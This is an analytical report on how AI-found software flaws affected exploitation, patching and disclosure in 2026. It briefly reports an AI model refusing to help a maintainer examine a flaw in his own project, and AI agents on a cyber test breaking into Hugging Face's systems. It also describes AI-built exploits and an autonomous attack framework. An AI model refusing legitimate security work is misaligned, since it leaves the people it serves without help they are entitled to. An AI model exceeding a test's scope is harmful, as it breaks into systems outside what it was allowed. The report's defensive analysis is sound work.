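| VulnCheck, all exploited flaws | Any age, first evidence in the period | 74 a month (2025) | 83 a month (January–June) | 1.8%, then 1.4% |
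| VulnCheck, early exploitation | Exploited by 31 days after publication | 28 a month (2025) | 32 a month (January–June) | 0.7%, then 0.5% |
| Mosk | Flaws of 13 firms, exploited within three months | About 6.5 a month (from 2024) | About 6.5 a month (after the April launch) | 1.9%, then lower |

Exploitation roughly kept pace with disclosure by Google's count but fell behind by VulnCheck's. The counts differ partly because they cover different periods. VulnCheck's figures end in June, while Google's include July and August, when disclosures passed 10,000 a month and zero-days jumped.

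VulnCheck's count also includes old flaws, which don't become more numerous when companies disclose new ones. But even its count of flaws less than a year old was only about 23% higher than in the average half-year of 2025, so the inclusion of old flaws isn't the whole explanation.

The two lists also cover different software. A third of VulnCheck's exploited flaws were in website content management systems, many of them in WordPress plug-ins. Google's list is much shorter, so six additional flaws a month would raise its 2025 average by more than half and VulnCheck's by 8%.

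### Are AI-found flaws more dangerous?

Garrity combined two lists of flaws, one of those Anthropic was credited with finding and one from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Of the 1,061 flaws that AI had helped find, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. This is close to the 1.4% rate for all flaws, and Garrity concludes that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited.

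The two percentages aren't comparable, though. The 1.4% is the number of flaws first exploited in the half-year, including some more than four years old, divided by the number of new CVEs. The 1.3% is the share of a specific set of AI-found flaws, many of them presumably recent, that were exploited. Mosk found that about 1% of flaws are exploited within two or three months of publication, so AI-found flaws may be slightly more attractive to attackers than others. But with only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%.

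Google's data suggest that the flaws AI finds tend to be more serious than others. According to Mascellino, 50% of the flaws that Google thinks AI found would let an attacker run commands remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Google rated 58% of the AI-found group as medium-risk, compared with 28% of the rest. But the remaining percentages imply that about 3% of each group was high-risk, so the worst flaws were no more common among those AI found. Google thinks the pattern largely reflects where researchers point their AI agents, often at critical infrastructure.

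Garrity argues that Project Glasswing has so far fallen short of its publicity. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings, but Garrity could trace only 126 published CVEs to them, and only one of those had been exploited. The CVE count understates what Mythos found, because companies that use the model to search their own code need not credit Anthropic. Measuring its effect on those companies requires looking at all the vulnerabilities they disclosed.

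### The companies with early access

Mosk did this for 13 organisations: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, IBM, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. IBM joined in May 2026 and the others in April. Mosk compared the change at these organisations with the change elsewhere over the same months. A simple comparison with other firms would mislead, because Anthropic chose these organisations for the importance of their software.

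The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using any of its models. The second is 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Intel and several banks. These firms resemble the 13 more closely, but some may have gained access when Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations on 2 June, so the comparison with them ends in May.

For disclosures, the model is

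log(1 + *N*) = *α* + *δ* + *β* × access + error

Here *N* is the number of flaws a firm disclosed in a month, and "Access" is 1 for a firm that has Mythos and 0 otherwise. *α* is a constant for each firm that removes lasting differences between firms, and *δ* is a constant for each month that removes changes affecting all firms alike, so *β* measures the additional growth at firms with access.

With the Chinese firms as the comparison group, *β* is 0.784, which means that disclosures rose by about 120%, or 36 flaws per firm per month. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 45% to 230%. A placebo test that sets the launch date a year earlier shows no effect.

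The increase was only about 40% when measured against the 26 non-Chinese firms. That comparison covers the first two months, before the steepest growth, and those firms could also use other American AI models. The release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February may account for part of the larger estimate. When Mosk allows for a separate change from that month, the increase attributed to Mythos falls from about 120% to about 63%. The estimates all show that disclosures grew, but it is uncertain how much of the growth is due to Mythos.

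The increase included serious flaws. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times relative to the Chinese firms, and flaws exploitable remotely without a password roughly doubled. The average firm's own staff found about 4 of its published flaws per month before the firm had access to Mythos and 32 per month afterwards. Outside researchers who had worked only on these firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' products, so some of the effort that Mythos displaced went into searching other software.

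### Why a lower share did not mean fewer attacks

Mosk then looked at which of these flaws attackers exploited. The share exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, from 1.4% before the launch. The share exploited within three months fell by 1.2 points relative to the other large firms, from 1.9%, so both shares fell by about two thirds. The three-month result against the Chinese firms and the one-month result against the other large firms are not statistically significant, and Mosk calls the decline suggestive.

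Both before and after the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. At 29 monthly disclosures per firm, that is 6.5 out of about 380, or 1.7%. If disclosures rise by two thirds and attackers ignore all the new flaws, the share falls to 1.0% even though attackers' behavior has not changed.

The same arithmetic applies to zero-days. Their number stayed at about four a month, while their share of disclosures fell by 60% to 70%. A company often learns of a zero-day because someone is already exploiting it, whereas a flaw found by searching code usually has no attacker yet, so adding many such flaws automatically lowers the zero-day share. If the firms were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days should also have fallen. Mosk therefore finds no proof of pre-emption, though it could still appear later,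 since before the launch attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September.

The number of flaws with public exploit code did rise, by about two thirds relative to the other large firms, roughly in proportion to disclosures. The new flaws also scored as high as the old ones on the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public forecast of how likely attackers are to use each flaw. The scores depend partly on the type of flaw and on whether exploit code exists, so they are an imperfect measure of what attackers want.

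The finding of no change in attacks has wide margins of error. Mosk says it rules out a doubling but not a moderate rise or fall. The published standard errors suggest that the number of flaws exploited within three months could have fallen by two thirds or risen by almost 40%. The number of exploited n-days alone could have nearly tripled, so the study doesn't contradict Google's finding that n-day attacks increased. The study also compares the number of exploited flaws only with those of the 26 other large firms, so this comparison includes only two months of disclosures after the launch, April and May.

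The numbers are also inconsistent. Mosk gives an average of 0.23 exploited flaws per firm per month, which is only three a month for 13 firms, not 6.5. Another table in the study implies about 168 such flaws over 27 months, or 6.2 a month, which supports the higher figure. But the lower average comes from the regressions behind the finding of no change, so that finding needs checking.

The comparison with Chinese products has a different weakness, because investigators first noticed attacks on those products a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for the 13 firms. The Chinese group had only eight flaws exploited within three months. Some of the 13 firms also detect attacks themselves, though Mosk gets a similar result using only CISA's catalogue.

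### Attackers who used AI

Documented cases are still few, but they became more serious during the year. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes the first confirmed case, which Google disclosed in May. A criminal group had an exploit for an unknown flaw in a popular administration tool and planned to use it against many victims. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the code included a severity score the model had made up. The group's mistakes probably spoiled the attack, and the vendor issued a patch after Google reported the flaw.

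In September Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets, but two months later it had. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that analysts searching an exposed server found a framework that produced exploits for newly patched flaws and launched them without a human. The server also held data stolen from victims and conventional attack tools, so some of the data may have been stolen without the AI framework. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google hasn't said how many victims there were.

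The attacks on PaperCut, a maker of print management software, had a wider reach. Attackers exploited two flaws in its software as zero-days in late August. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after disclosure, GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, and its operators are believed to have built their exploits with AI too. In one case they gained control of an organisation's network within minutes. Although this was mass exploitation, it adds only two to an annual count of exploited flaws.

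The outcome was similar for a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote support software, although here AI helped the defenders first. An AI agent from Hacktron AI discovered the flaw on its own, and BeyondTrust's customers learned of it in February. Greig reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were within a week. They stole data and installed malicious programs. It isn't known whether any of them used AI. The case confirms that attackers sometimes exploit flaws that AI finds, and it happened two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Google still calls the exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator, not an established trend.

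By autumn, attackers were also using free AI tools written for security testing. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 13 November the FBI issued an alert about one of them, ARTEX, which attackers had used since August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Users of such tools include criminals and suspected Chinese spies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the overall change as crossing a significant threshold. However, the tools mostly exploit known weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and stolen passwords, and for now they work fast but leave obvious traces.

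Large thefts don't necessarily depend on any of this. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. The hackers had prepared for months, partly through sham job interviews, and hijacked an AI tool belonging to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal argued in *The Jerusalem Post* in November that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Neither a rise in losses nor a flat count of exploited flaws is good evidence of whether attackers are using AI.

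### Why attacks may have lagged behind discovery

Investigators certainly miss some attacks. Only 12 of the 61 flaws that attackers used on VulnCheck's bait machines were in CISA's catalogue. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thinks there are probably many more AI-built zero-days than the one the group traced. But investigators missed attacks in earlier years too, so this can explain the gap only if they now miss a larger share. That is possible, because they have twice as many new flaws to watch for, but the AI tools that attackers currently use are unusually easy to notice. Investigators are therefore more likely to miss a quiet spying operation than a large increase in indiscriminate attacks.

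Restricted access is a better explanation for the modest rise in zero-days. Attackers had no authorised access to Mythos Preview, and the open models of mid-2026 were much worse at developing exploits. Restricted access doesn't explain much about n-days, where the patch already points attackers to the flaw and a weaker model may be good enough. The framework that Google found could use several leading models as well as privately run ones. Google suggests that attackers may find using n-days more efficient than searching for zero-days, which fits the faster growth in n-day exploitation.

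Some of the lag arises because evidence of attacks takes time to appear. In VulnCheck's 2025 data, 62% of exploited flaws had been public for more than a month before the first evidence of an attack, so most of the attacks on flaws disclosed in July and August would not have appeared in the figures by the end of August. Many of the flaws that AI has found also aren't public yet, and attackers can't work backwards from a patch until one exists. Mosk notes that Anthropic reported more than 10,000 serious findings by its partners within a month, while the 13 firms published only about 470 additional flaws a month.

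Attackers' limited capacity would keep attacks down for longer. Mosk points out that exploit code grew with disclosures while attacks did not, as expected if attackers can handle only so many flaws and choose the most profitable. This pattern also fits the work-averse attacker, who keeps using an old exploit while it is still profitable. But the growth in exploit code is uncertain, and much of the new AI-written code doesn't work, which weakens this evidence. Markovic quotes Google's complaint about a flood of such exploits.

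Delay and limited capacity seem to explain the first half of 2026 best, but they lead to different forecasts. If delay is the main reason, exploitation will rise over the next year even if AI models stop improving. If limited capacity is the main reason, exploitation will rise only when AI takes over more of the work that skilled intruders now do. The PaperCut campaign and the framework on the exposed server suggest that AI has started to take over this work, although neither shows how many attackers can use it this way.

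## How fast defenders can find, fix and install patches

Attackers have not yet exploited most of the flaws that AI has found, so defenders have some time to repair them. Someone has to check each report, write a fix and release it, and then owners have to install it on every machine. If owners install the patches before attackers exploit the flaws, many new flaws will cause extra work but little extra damage. Otherwise, a single flaw can let attackers into many organisations within days, and those organisations will all need help at once.

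### From report to release

In August 2026 the security company Wiz used AI to find flaws in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and many other websites. According to the company's timeline, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Wiz found the first flaw on 19 August and took two days to confirm that it let strangers run commands on sites built with Drupal and WordPress. Wiz reported the flaws on 24 August. The PHP team released patched versions 58 days later, on 21 October, but it took 28 of those days to acknowledge the report and begin work on a fix.

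A company that runs its own service can fix it much faster. When Wiz reported a flaw that let users run commands on GitHub's servers, GitHub fixed its hosted service within six hours, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. Organisations running GitHub's software on their own machines had to install the update themselves.

Releasing a patch can also take several steps. In May, Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) described a Linux kernel flaw that let anyone who could run a program on a machine take full control of it. Patches existed, but the distributions, the packaged versions of Linux that most people install, did not yet include them. Attackers can study a published patch during such a gap.

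Writing the fix may become the easiest stage to speed up. The AI systems in DARPA's 2025 final patched 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found, although someone still has to check that a patch doesn't break anything else. Mosk found that large vendors' fixes have not slowed as disclosures have grown.

### The load on maintainers and the CVE list

Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that companies depend on. Suppose a team of them can check 20 reports a month and starts to receive 40. After six months, 120 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait six months for an answer.

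Some projects have responded by no longer paying for reports, including curl and the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewarded people for finding flaws in open-source software. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of both programmes to AI-generated reports, which arrived faster than people could check them. Ending the payments discourages careless reports, but correct ones take even more work, because someone must fix the flaw as well as check the report. In *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, the startup AISLE describes how its system found all 12 in one batch of OpenSSL flaws.

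Checking the 10,000 serious findings that Anthropic's partners reported in a month would take 30,000 hours at three hours each, or about 15 people working full time for a year. Most of those partners are large companies with paid security staff, and figures for volunteer projects are scarce.

The CVE list is also growing faster, with an average of about 316 new entries a day up to 13 November 2026, compared with 132 a day in 2025. Issuing a number takes little effort, but someone also has to work out which products each flaw affects and how dangerous it is. Owners who rely on those assessments to decide what to patch must wait for them.

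### Installing the patch

Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), more than through stolen passwords. CyberScoop reports that in 2025 the 13,000 organisations Verizon studied fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully fix a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days.

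Mythos can't have caused this, because Verizon's data end in October 2025. A more likely reason is that organisations had more to patch. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that they had nearly 50% more catalogued flaws to patch than a year earlier.

The security firm Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion records, each covering one flaw on one machine. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) gives the share still unpatched at intervals after CISA listed the flaw:

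| Time after listing | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 days | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 days | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 364 days | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Qualys found that owners patched half of the affected machines within four weeks in 2025, compared with Verizon's figure of 43 days. Verizon appears to count a flaw as fixed only when an organisation has patched every affected machine, while Qualys counts each machine separately.

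Another chart in the Qualys report puts the share still open after about three months at 12% instead of 21%. The lower figure may leave out machines that were still unpatched when the study ended, which would explain most of the difference. The 21% figure is the better guide to what an attacker would find.

Writing for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) argues that defenders had too much to do in 2025 and did not slow down. The number of vulnerability records rose by 78% in a year, and organisations closed more of them than ever. Abbasi also suggests that people have reached something like a physical limit on patching speed, and that only automation can help. Qualys sells such automation, and its table doesn't show a fixed limit. The share of records still open after 28 days fell from 44.6% to 27.0% in two years, although the share open after the first week changed much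 less.

Patching speed depends heavily on the type of machine. Qualys examined 52 prominent flaws and found median patching times of under 14 days on PCs and similar devices, where automatic patching is common. The median was 232 days for a flaw in Cisco's network equipment and 231 days for one in F5's. Updating such equipment often means shutting down part of a network, so owners wait for a planned outage.

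Qualys has no separate category for embedded devices such as cameras and medical equipment, which some owners can't patch at all. Small organisations are probably also under-represented, since the data come from a security company's customers. In the British survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only about a third of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks. A small firm that works mainly in a browser and uses online services may still be safer than a large one with old servers, because other companies install most of the small firm's patches.

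### Why the average patching time misleads

Two companies with the same average patching time can have very different numbers of exposed machines when attacks begin. For example, one company might patch 900 of its 1,000 machines on day 2 and the last 100 on day 200, for an average of about 22 days, while another patches all 1,000 of its machines on day 22. If attacks begin on day 5, the first company has 100 exposed machines and the second has 1,000. If they begin on day 30, the first still has 100 and the second has none.

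Average patch times can improve while exposure gets worse. In the Qualys data, the average time from detecting a flaw to fixing it fell from 32.0 days in 2024 to 23.6 days in 2025, yet the share still open after four weeks rose from 27% to 35%. The average covers only machines that somebody eventually patched, so it leaves out the ones that stay exposed longest.

The share of machines still unpatched also determines whether an attack is profitable. Suppose attackers can reach 100,000 machines with the same flaw, and owners patch them at the 2025 rate. About 68,000 would still be vulnerable after seven days, and 35,000 after 28 days. An exploit that needs 50,000 targets to break even would make money if it were ready after seven days, but not after 28. Faster exploit development can therefore make an attack profitable even if owners patch as quickly as before. A worm also spreads faster when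 a larger share of machines is unpatched.

### Keeping a fix secret until its release

Finders and vendors normally keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready, a practice called an embargo. This is difficult for open-source projects, which often discuss and test their fixes in public. They may describe a fix vaguely to try to hide its importance.

In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported that keeping the description of a flaw vague no longer helped. He had shared a fix for a flaw in a web component, and within about ten minutes his website was receiving attempts to exploit it. A fix like this would normally take a few days, with a release within a week or two (Willison, 2026). He also found that his own AI agents could find the flaw from a rough description, so a rumour would have been enough to locate it before the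 patch was public. tl;dr sec reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an exploit in under a minute.

The probes came after the fix was public, so they suggest that someone was automatically watching for changes to the code, not that strangers had acted on a rumour. The test with the agents shows what a rumour can reveal, but Madhavapeddy knew the software well, and the flaw may have been easy to find. Nobody has tested how often a vague hint is enough to find a difficult flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, nevertheless passes on Willison's conclusion that open-source projects need a new process. According to a reader's comment on that post, Madhavapeddy suggests developing fixes in private, releasing updates continuously and having network companies block attacks until owners can patch.

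Some maintainers had begun to doubt embargoes months earlier. In an April discussion on a security mailing list, one participant argued that maintainers should treat a flaw found by an AI model as already public, because anyone who asks a similar question will probably find it too. Tarreau (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that he increasingly did so. But if maintainers publish a flaw before a patch exists, owners may be able to do little except switch the software off.

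### Whether both sides find the same flaws

When defenders fix a flaw that an attacker secretly holds, the attacker can no longer use it on patched machines. How often this happens depends on how often both sides find the same flaws. In 2017 RAND estimated that a zero-day exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before it became public, and that outsiders rediscovered about 5.7% of the flaws in a private stock each year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4%. This made embargoes fairly safe, but it also meant that the flaws defenders found were rarely ones attackers held.

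AI could increase the overlap between the flaws defenders find and the flaws attackers know by making the defenders' search more thorough. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and an attacker knows 20 of them. If defenders find and fix 100 at random, they can expect to remove two of the attacker's 20. If they fix 500, they can expect to remove ten. The overlap would be larger still if both sides used similar models, which tend to search the same places, and smaller if the attacker specialised in flaws that models miss.

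A higher overlap also makes embargoes riskier. If outsiders rediscovered half of all flaws each year, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days would be about 16%. Finding a flaw first would then be more likely to stop attackers from using it, but only if the patch came quickly. Wiz found the first flaw partly with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, and the PHP team took 58 days to release its fix. Another group with similar models could plausibly have found the flaw in that time.

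Mosk found no fall in zero-days at the companies with early access to Mythos, so there is still no evidence of such disarmament. The test on curl is more encouraging. It suggests that defenders can fix most of the flaws that current models can find in one program, provided its developers don't add new ones as quickly.

### CISA's three-day deadline

On 10 June 2026 CISA ordered US civilian agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days and let the least dangerous wait. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives as one reason that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack. The directive sets the deadline by four criteria:

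- The public can reach the machine, for example over the internet.
- CISA's catalogue lists the flaw as exploited.
- An attacker can automate every step needed to exploit it.
- The attacker gains total rather than partial control.

The third criterion comes closest to asking whether mass exploitation is possible. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines it as reliable automation of everything from finding targets to breaking in. CERT/CC lists deadlines for all 16 combinations of answers, which reduce to a few rules:

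| Criteria met | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Three or four | 3 days |
| Two | 14 days, or 60 if they are automation and total control |
| One | 14 days if CISA lists the flaw; 60 if the machine is exposed or the attack can be automated; next major upgrade if the only one is total control |
| None | Next major upgrade |

If a listed flaw gives total control and has a three-day deadline, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in. A flaw that meets the other three criteria can get a three-day deadline before any attack on it is known. CISA itself assesses every CVE for automation and impact, so the system depends on CISA keeping up with the growing number of CVEs. If AI lets attackers automate more kinds of attack, CISA will also have to revise earlier assessments, and more flaws will need patching within three days.

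The workload may be manageable. CISA found that only 1% of flaws at one large agency fell under the three-day deadline, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run the section responsible for the catalogue, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet such a deadline today, and he expects it to apply often. When the directive came out, he and a colleague at the security firm runZero counted 31 catalogue entries that already had three-day deadlines.

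The patching data support Beardsley's doubt, since at least 60% of machines were still unpatched a week after listing in every year Qualys studied. Federal agencies may do better because they can postpone most of their other patches, which those organisations weren't free to do. The accompanying guidance recommends that agencies identify the most urgent cases within two hours of a listing, collect evidence and patch within 24 hours, and finish a report on any break-in within 72 hours, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. An agency without staff on duty at night would struggle to do this, and no agency can install a patch that the vendor is still writing.

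Installing updates quickly is also risky, because an update can be malicious, as it was for NotPetya's first victims. GitHub's updating tool waits three days for this reason, and by then CISA's deadline would have passed. Organisations can reduce this conflict by letting urgent security fixes skip the wait, but an attacker could try to disguise a malicious update as an urgent fix.

Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new deadlines, so no results are available yet. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by the same date.

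### Who should get the strongest models first

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable model. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* calls it sensible to start with the largest vendors, because models work best on software like the code they were trained on, such as browsers and the Linux kernel. Patches for that software also protect the most people.

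The objection is that everyone else has to wait. Schneier on Security gives the examples of industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banks' software. Mythos is probably worse at finding flaws in these products without expert help, but a determined attacker may have that expertise, and the products' makers may have few people to search for flaws. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports that governments and banks have asked Anthropic for access.

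Madhavapeddy's case supports the objection. Claude Fable refused to help him examine a flaw in his own project, so he used DeepSeek instead. The restriction hindered him but would not have stopped an attacker, who could also have used DeepSeek. But this was one flaw, and apparently not a hard one. The open model Kimi K3 did far worse than the leading closed models at exploiting browser flaws, so restrictions probably delay difficult attacks more than easy ones.

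Wider access to models that find flaws would do little for volunteer projects that already have too many reports, unless the models can also write and test the fixes.

For those who do get early access, the benefit depends on how quickly patches reach users. Open models have recently been four to seven months behind closed ones. If a vendor finds a flaw on its first day with a new model and takes two months to release a patch, owners have two to five months to install it before an equally capable open model appears. At the 2025 patching rate in the Qualys data, 28% of machines would still be vulnerable after two months and 16% after five. Those data cover flaws already under attack, which owners have most reason to patch, so the real shares may be higher. For network equipment that takes as long to patch as Cisco's did, more than half would still be vulnerable when the open model appeared.

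## Measurements that would signal a step change

System owners have more time to patch if somebody notices early that attacks are getting worse. AI developers have written formal warning levels for cyber risk, but these describe what a model can do in tests. Data on attacks reflect the harm more directly, but they arrive later and can be misleading.

### Thresholds already in use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

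OpenAI's models have reached both levels. In February 2026, the company released the first model it treated as High. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, partly because Astra had broken through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger safeguards, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

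OpenAI gives no number for "many", so the rating involves judgement. Irregular, the outside firm that tested Astra, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single cyber level, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Reaching a lower alert threshold prompts a closer assessment. Google DeepMind acknowledges that such assessments are often partly subjective. The framework doesn't record whether any model has reached the level.

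Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic had still withheld Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, so a developer can act without a formal threshold. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes an emerging consensus on cyber thresholds, but these three policies differ on whether to include any.

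Governments have mostly built on the companies' work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses such laws, defines the risk in words, as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks. CISA's three-day patching rule depends partly on real attacks, but it applies to single flaws and sets no level at which exploitation as a whole becomes an emergency.

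### Why a capable model is an early sign

A dangerous model causes harm only after an attacker gets access to it, uses it on machines that are still vulnerable and gains something from the break-in. OpenAI limits Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers and defenders, which makes access harder. The thresholds are also meant to prevent rare disasters. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage, far less than that.

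A threshold can also come too late, because most organisations are not hardened targets and attackers can do a lot of damage with models that OpenAI would rate below Critical. By August, when Astra had not yet been released, Google's count of exploited flaws was about 70% above its 2025 average. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical.

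Capability tests can still give useful warning. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, defenders have a few months after a closed model's scores jump before anyone can download a similarly capable model.

### Six signs in the attack data

The table lists six signs of a lasting change in attacks. No authority has set cut-offs for them, so those in the last column are this report's proposals and should be revised when better data is available.

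| Sign | Data source | Latest value | Main way it misleads | Proposed cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws exploited within about 30 days, grouped by publication date | VulnCheck | About 200 for the first half of 2026 | More flaws get CVE numbers | 300 in two consecutive half-years |
| Zero-days per month | Google | Average of 11 in 2026, with 22 in August | Investigators get better at finding them | 48 in three months |
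| Mass exploitation of software with few users | No regular series | Unknown | Few sensors watch rare software | Share doubles within a year |
| Separate groups using a new exploit within a week | Google | Six, for one flaw | Analysts may count one group twice | None until a baseline exists |
| N-days attacked while many machines are unpatched | VulnCheck and Qualys | About 20% of n-days in early 2026 | More new flaws are available to attack | 25% in two consecutive half-years |
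| Firms with serious losses in the same week | Insurers and regulators | No public figure | Firms report late or not at all | 4 in every 1,000 |

**Early exploitation.** *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives comparable counts of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. If flaws were exploited independently of one another, a count of 200 would typically vary by about 14 by chance, so 300 would be far outside the normal range. The test requires two half-years so that a single burst can't satisfy it. It uses the number of exploited flaws rather than their share of disclosures because the share can fall even when attacks don't.

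This sign still depends on who issues CVE numbers. Garrity links much of the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 to three security organisations that began issuing far more CVEs for WordPress plug-ins. Some attacks on these plug-ins would previously have gone uncounted, so VulnCheck should report plug-ins separately. Evidence about the newest group of flaws will also take a few extra months to surface.

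**Software with few users.** Attacks on this software are the most direct test of whether exploits have become cheap. In the earlier break-even example, a $100,000 exploit needed 10,000 targets, so frequent mass attacks on programs with fewer than 1,000 exposed installations would suggest that attackers now pay much less. Researchers could match lists of exploited flaws with internet scans to estimate what share are in such programs. The estimate should exclude espionage, since spies may pay $100,000 to reach a single target. A doubling of the share within a year is an arbitrary threshold, but it would be easy to detect.

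**Separate groups.** The figure of six comes from one case, the BeyondTrust flaw, so it can't show what is normal. Mascellino calls the groups threat clusters, meaning sets of attacks that analysts think belong together, so two clusters may turn out to be the same gang. Public exploit code could also bring in several groups without any help from AI. Any cut-off would be a guess until Google or another firm publishes the number of groups using every new exploit over a year or so.

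**Attacks and patching.** In the Qualys data for 2025, about a third of affected machines were still unpatched a month after CISA listed a flaw. According to VulnCheck, attackers began exploiting 80 of 628 n-days (13%) within 31 days of publication in 2025, and 75 of 379 (20%) in the first half of 2026. The proposed cut-off of 25% is roughly double the 2025 share. Qualys counts from CISA's listing and VulnCheck from publication, so comparing the two gives only an approximation. A direct measurement would need the date of the patch, which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found for fewer than one exploited flaw in six.

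**Simultaneous losses** are the sign closest to the definition of a systemic threat. Suppose each of 1,000 insured firms has an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a year. The insurer would expect about one breach every five weeks. Four or more in the same week would happen by chance roughly once in 400 years, so a common cause would be far more likely. In practice, an insurer would replace the 1% with a rate from its own claims record. The total amount lost would be a worse measure, because one large theft, such as the $6.3 billion taken from Binance, can dominate a year without affecting other firms.

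### Testing the August jump in zero-days

A Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible number of events in a fixed period, provided the events are independent and their average rate is constant. If attackers exploit an average of 11 zero-days a month, the chance of 22 or more in a given month is

*P*(*X* ≥ 22) = 1 − the sum, over *k* from 0 to 21, of *e*^(−11) × 11^*k* / *k*! ≈ 0.002

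That is about 0.2%, or one month in 37 years. August looks like clear evidence of a change, but there are three reasons to be more cautious.

People noticed August because it was unusual. The chance that at least one of the first eight months of 2026 would reach 22 is about 1.8%. For someone watching six such series over those months, the chance that at least one would show a surprise this large is about 10%.

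Zero-days also aren't independent. Attackers often need several flaws for one attack, and one campaign can reveal them all at once, as with the two PaperCut flaws in August. If zero-days always came in pairs, averaging 5.5 pairs a month, a month with 22 or more would need at least 11 pairs. The chance of that is about 2.5% in any one month, and nearly one in five over eight months. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had the same problem in earlier work, where a standard forecasting model was unstable because exploitation records were sparse and came in bursts.

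Investigators may also have become better at finding zero-days. If better detection raised the expected number for August by 50%, from 11 to 16.5, there would be about an 11% chance of seeing 22 or more. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its annual counts can change as analysts discover past incidents, so the monthly average could change too.

If the average of 11 includes August, the test understates how unusual August was, because August itself raised the baseline. The other seven months averaged about 9.4, and with that baseline the chance of a month as high as August falls to 0.03%. August therefore deserves attention, but a fair test needs months that nobody had seen when the rule was set.

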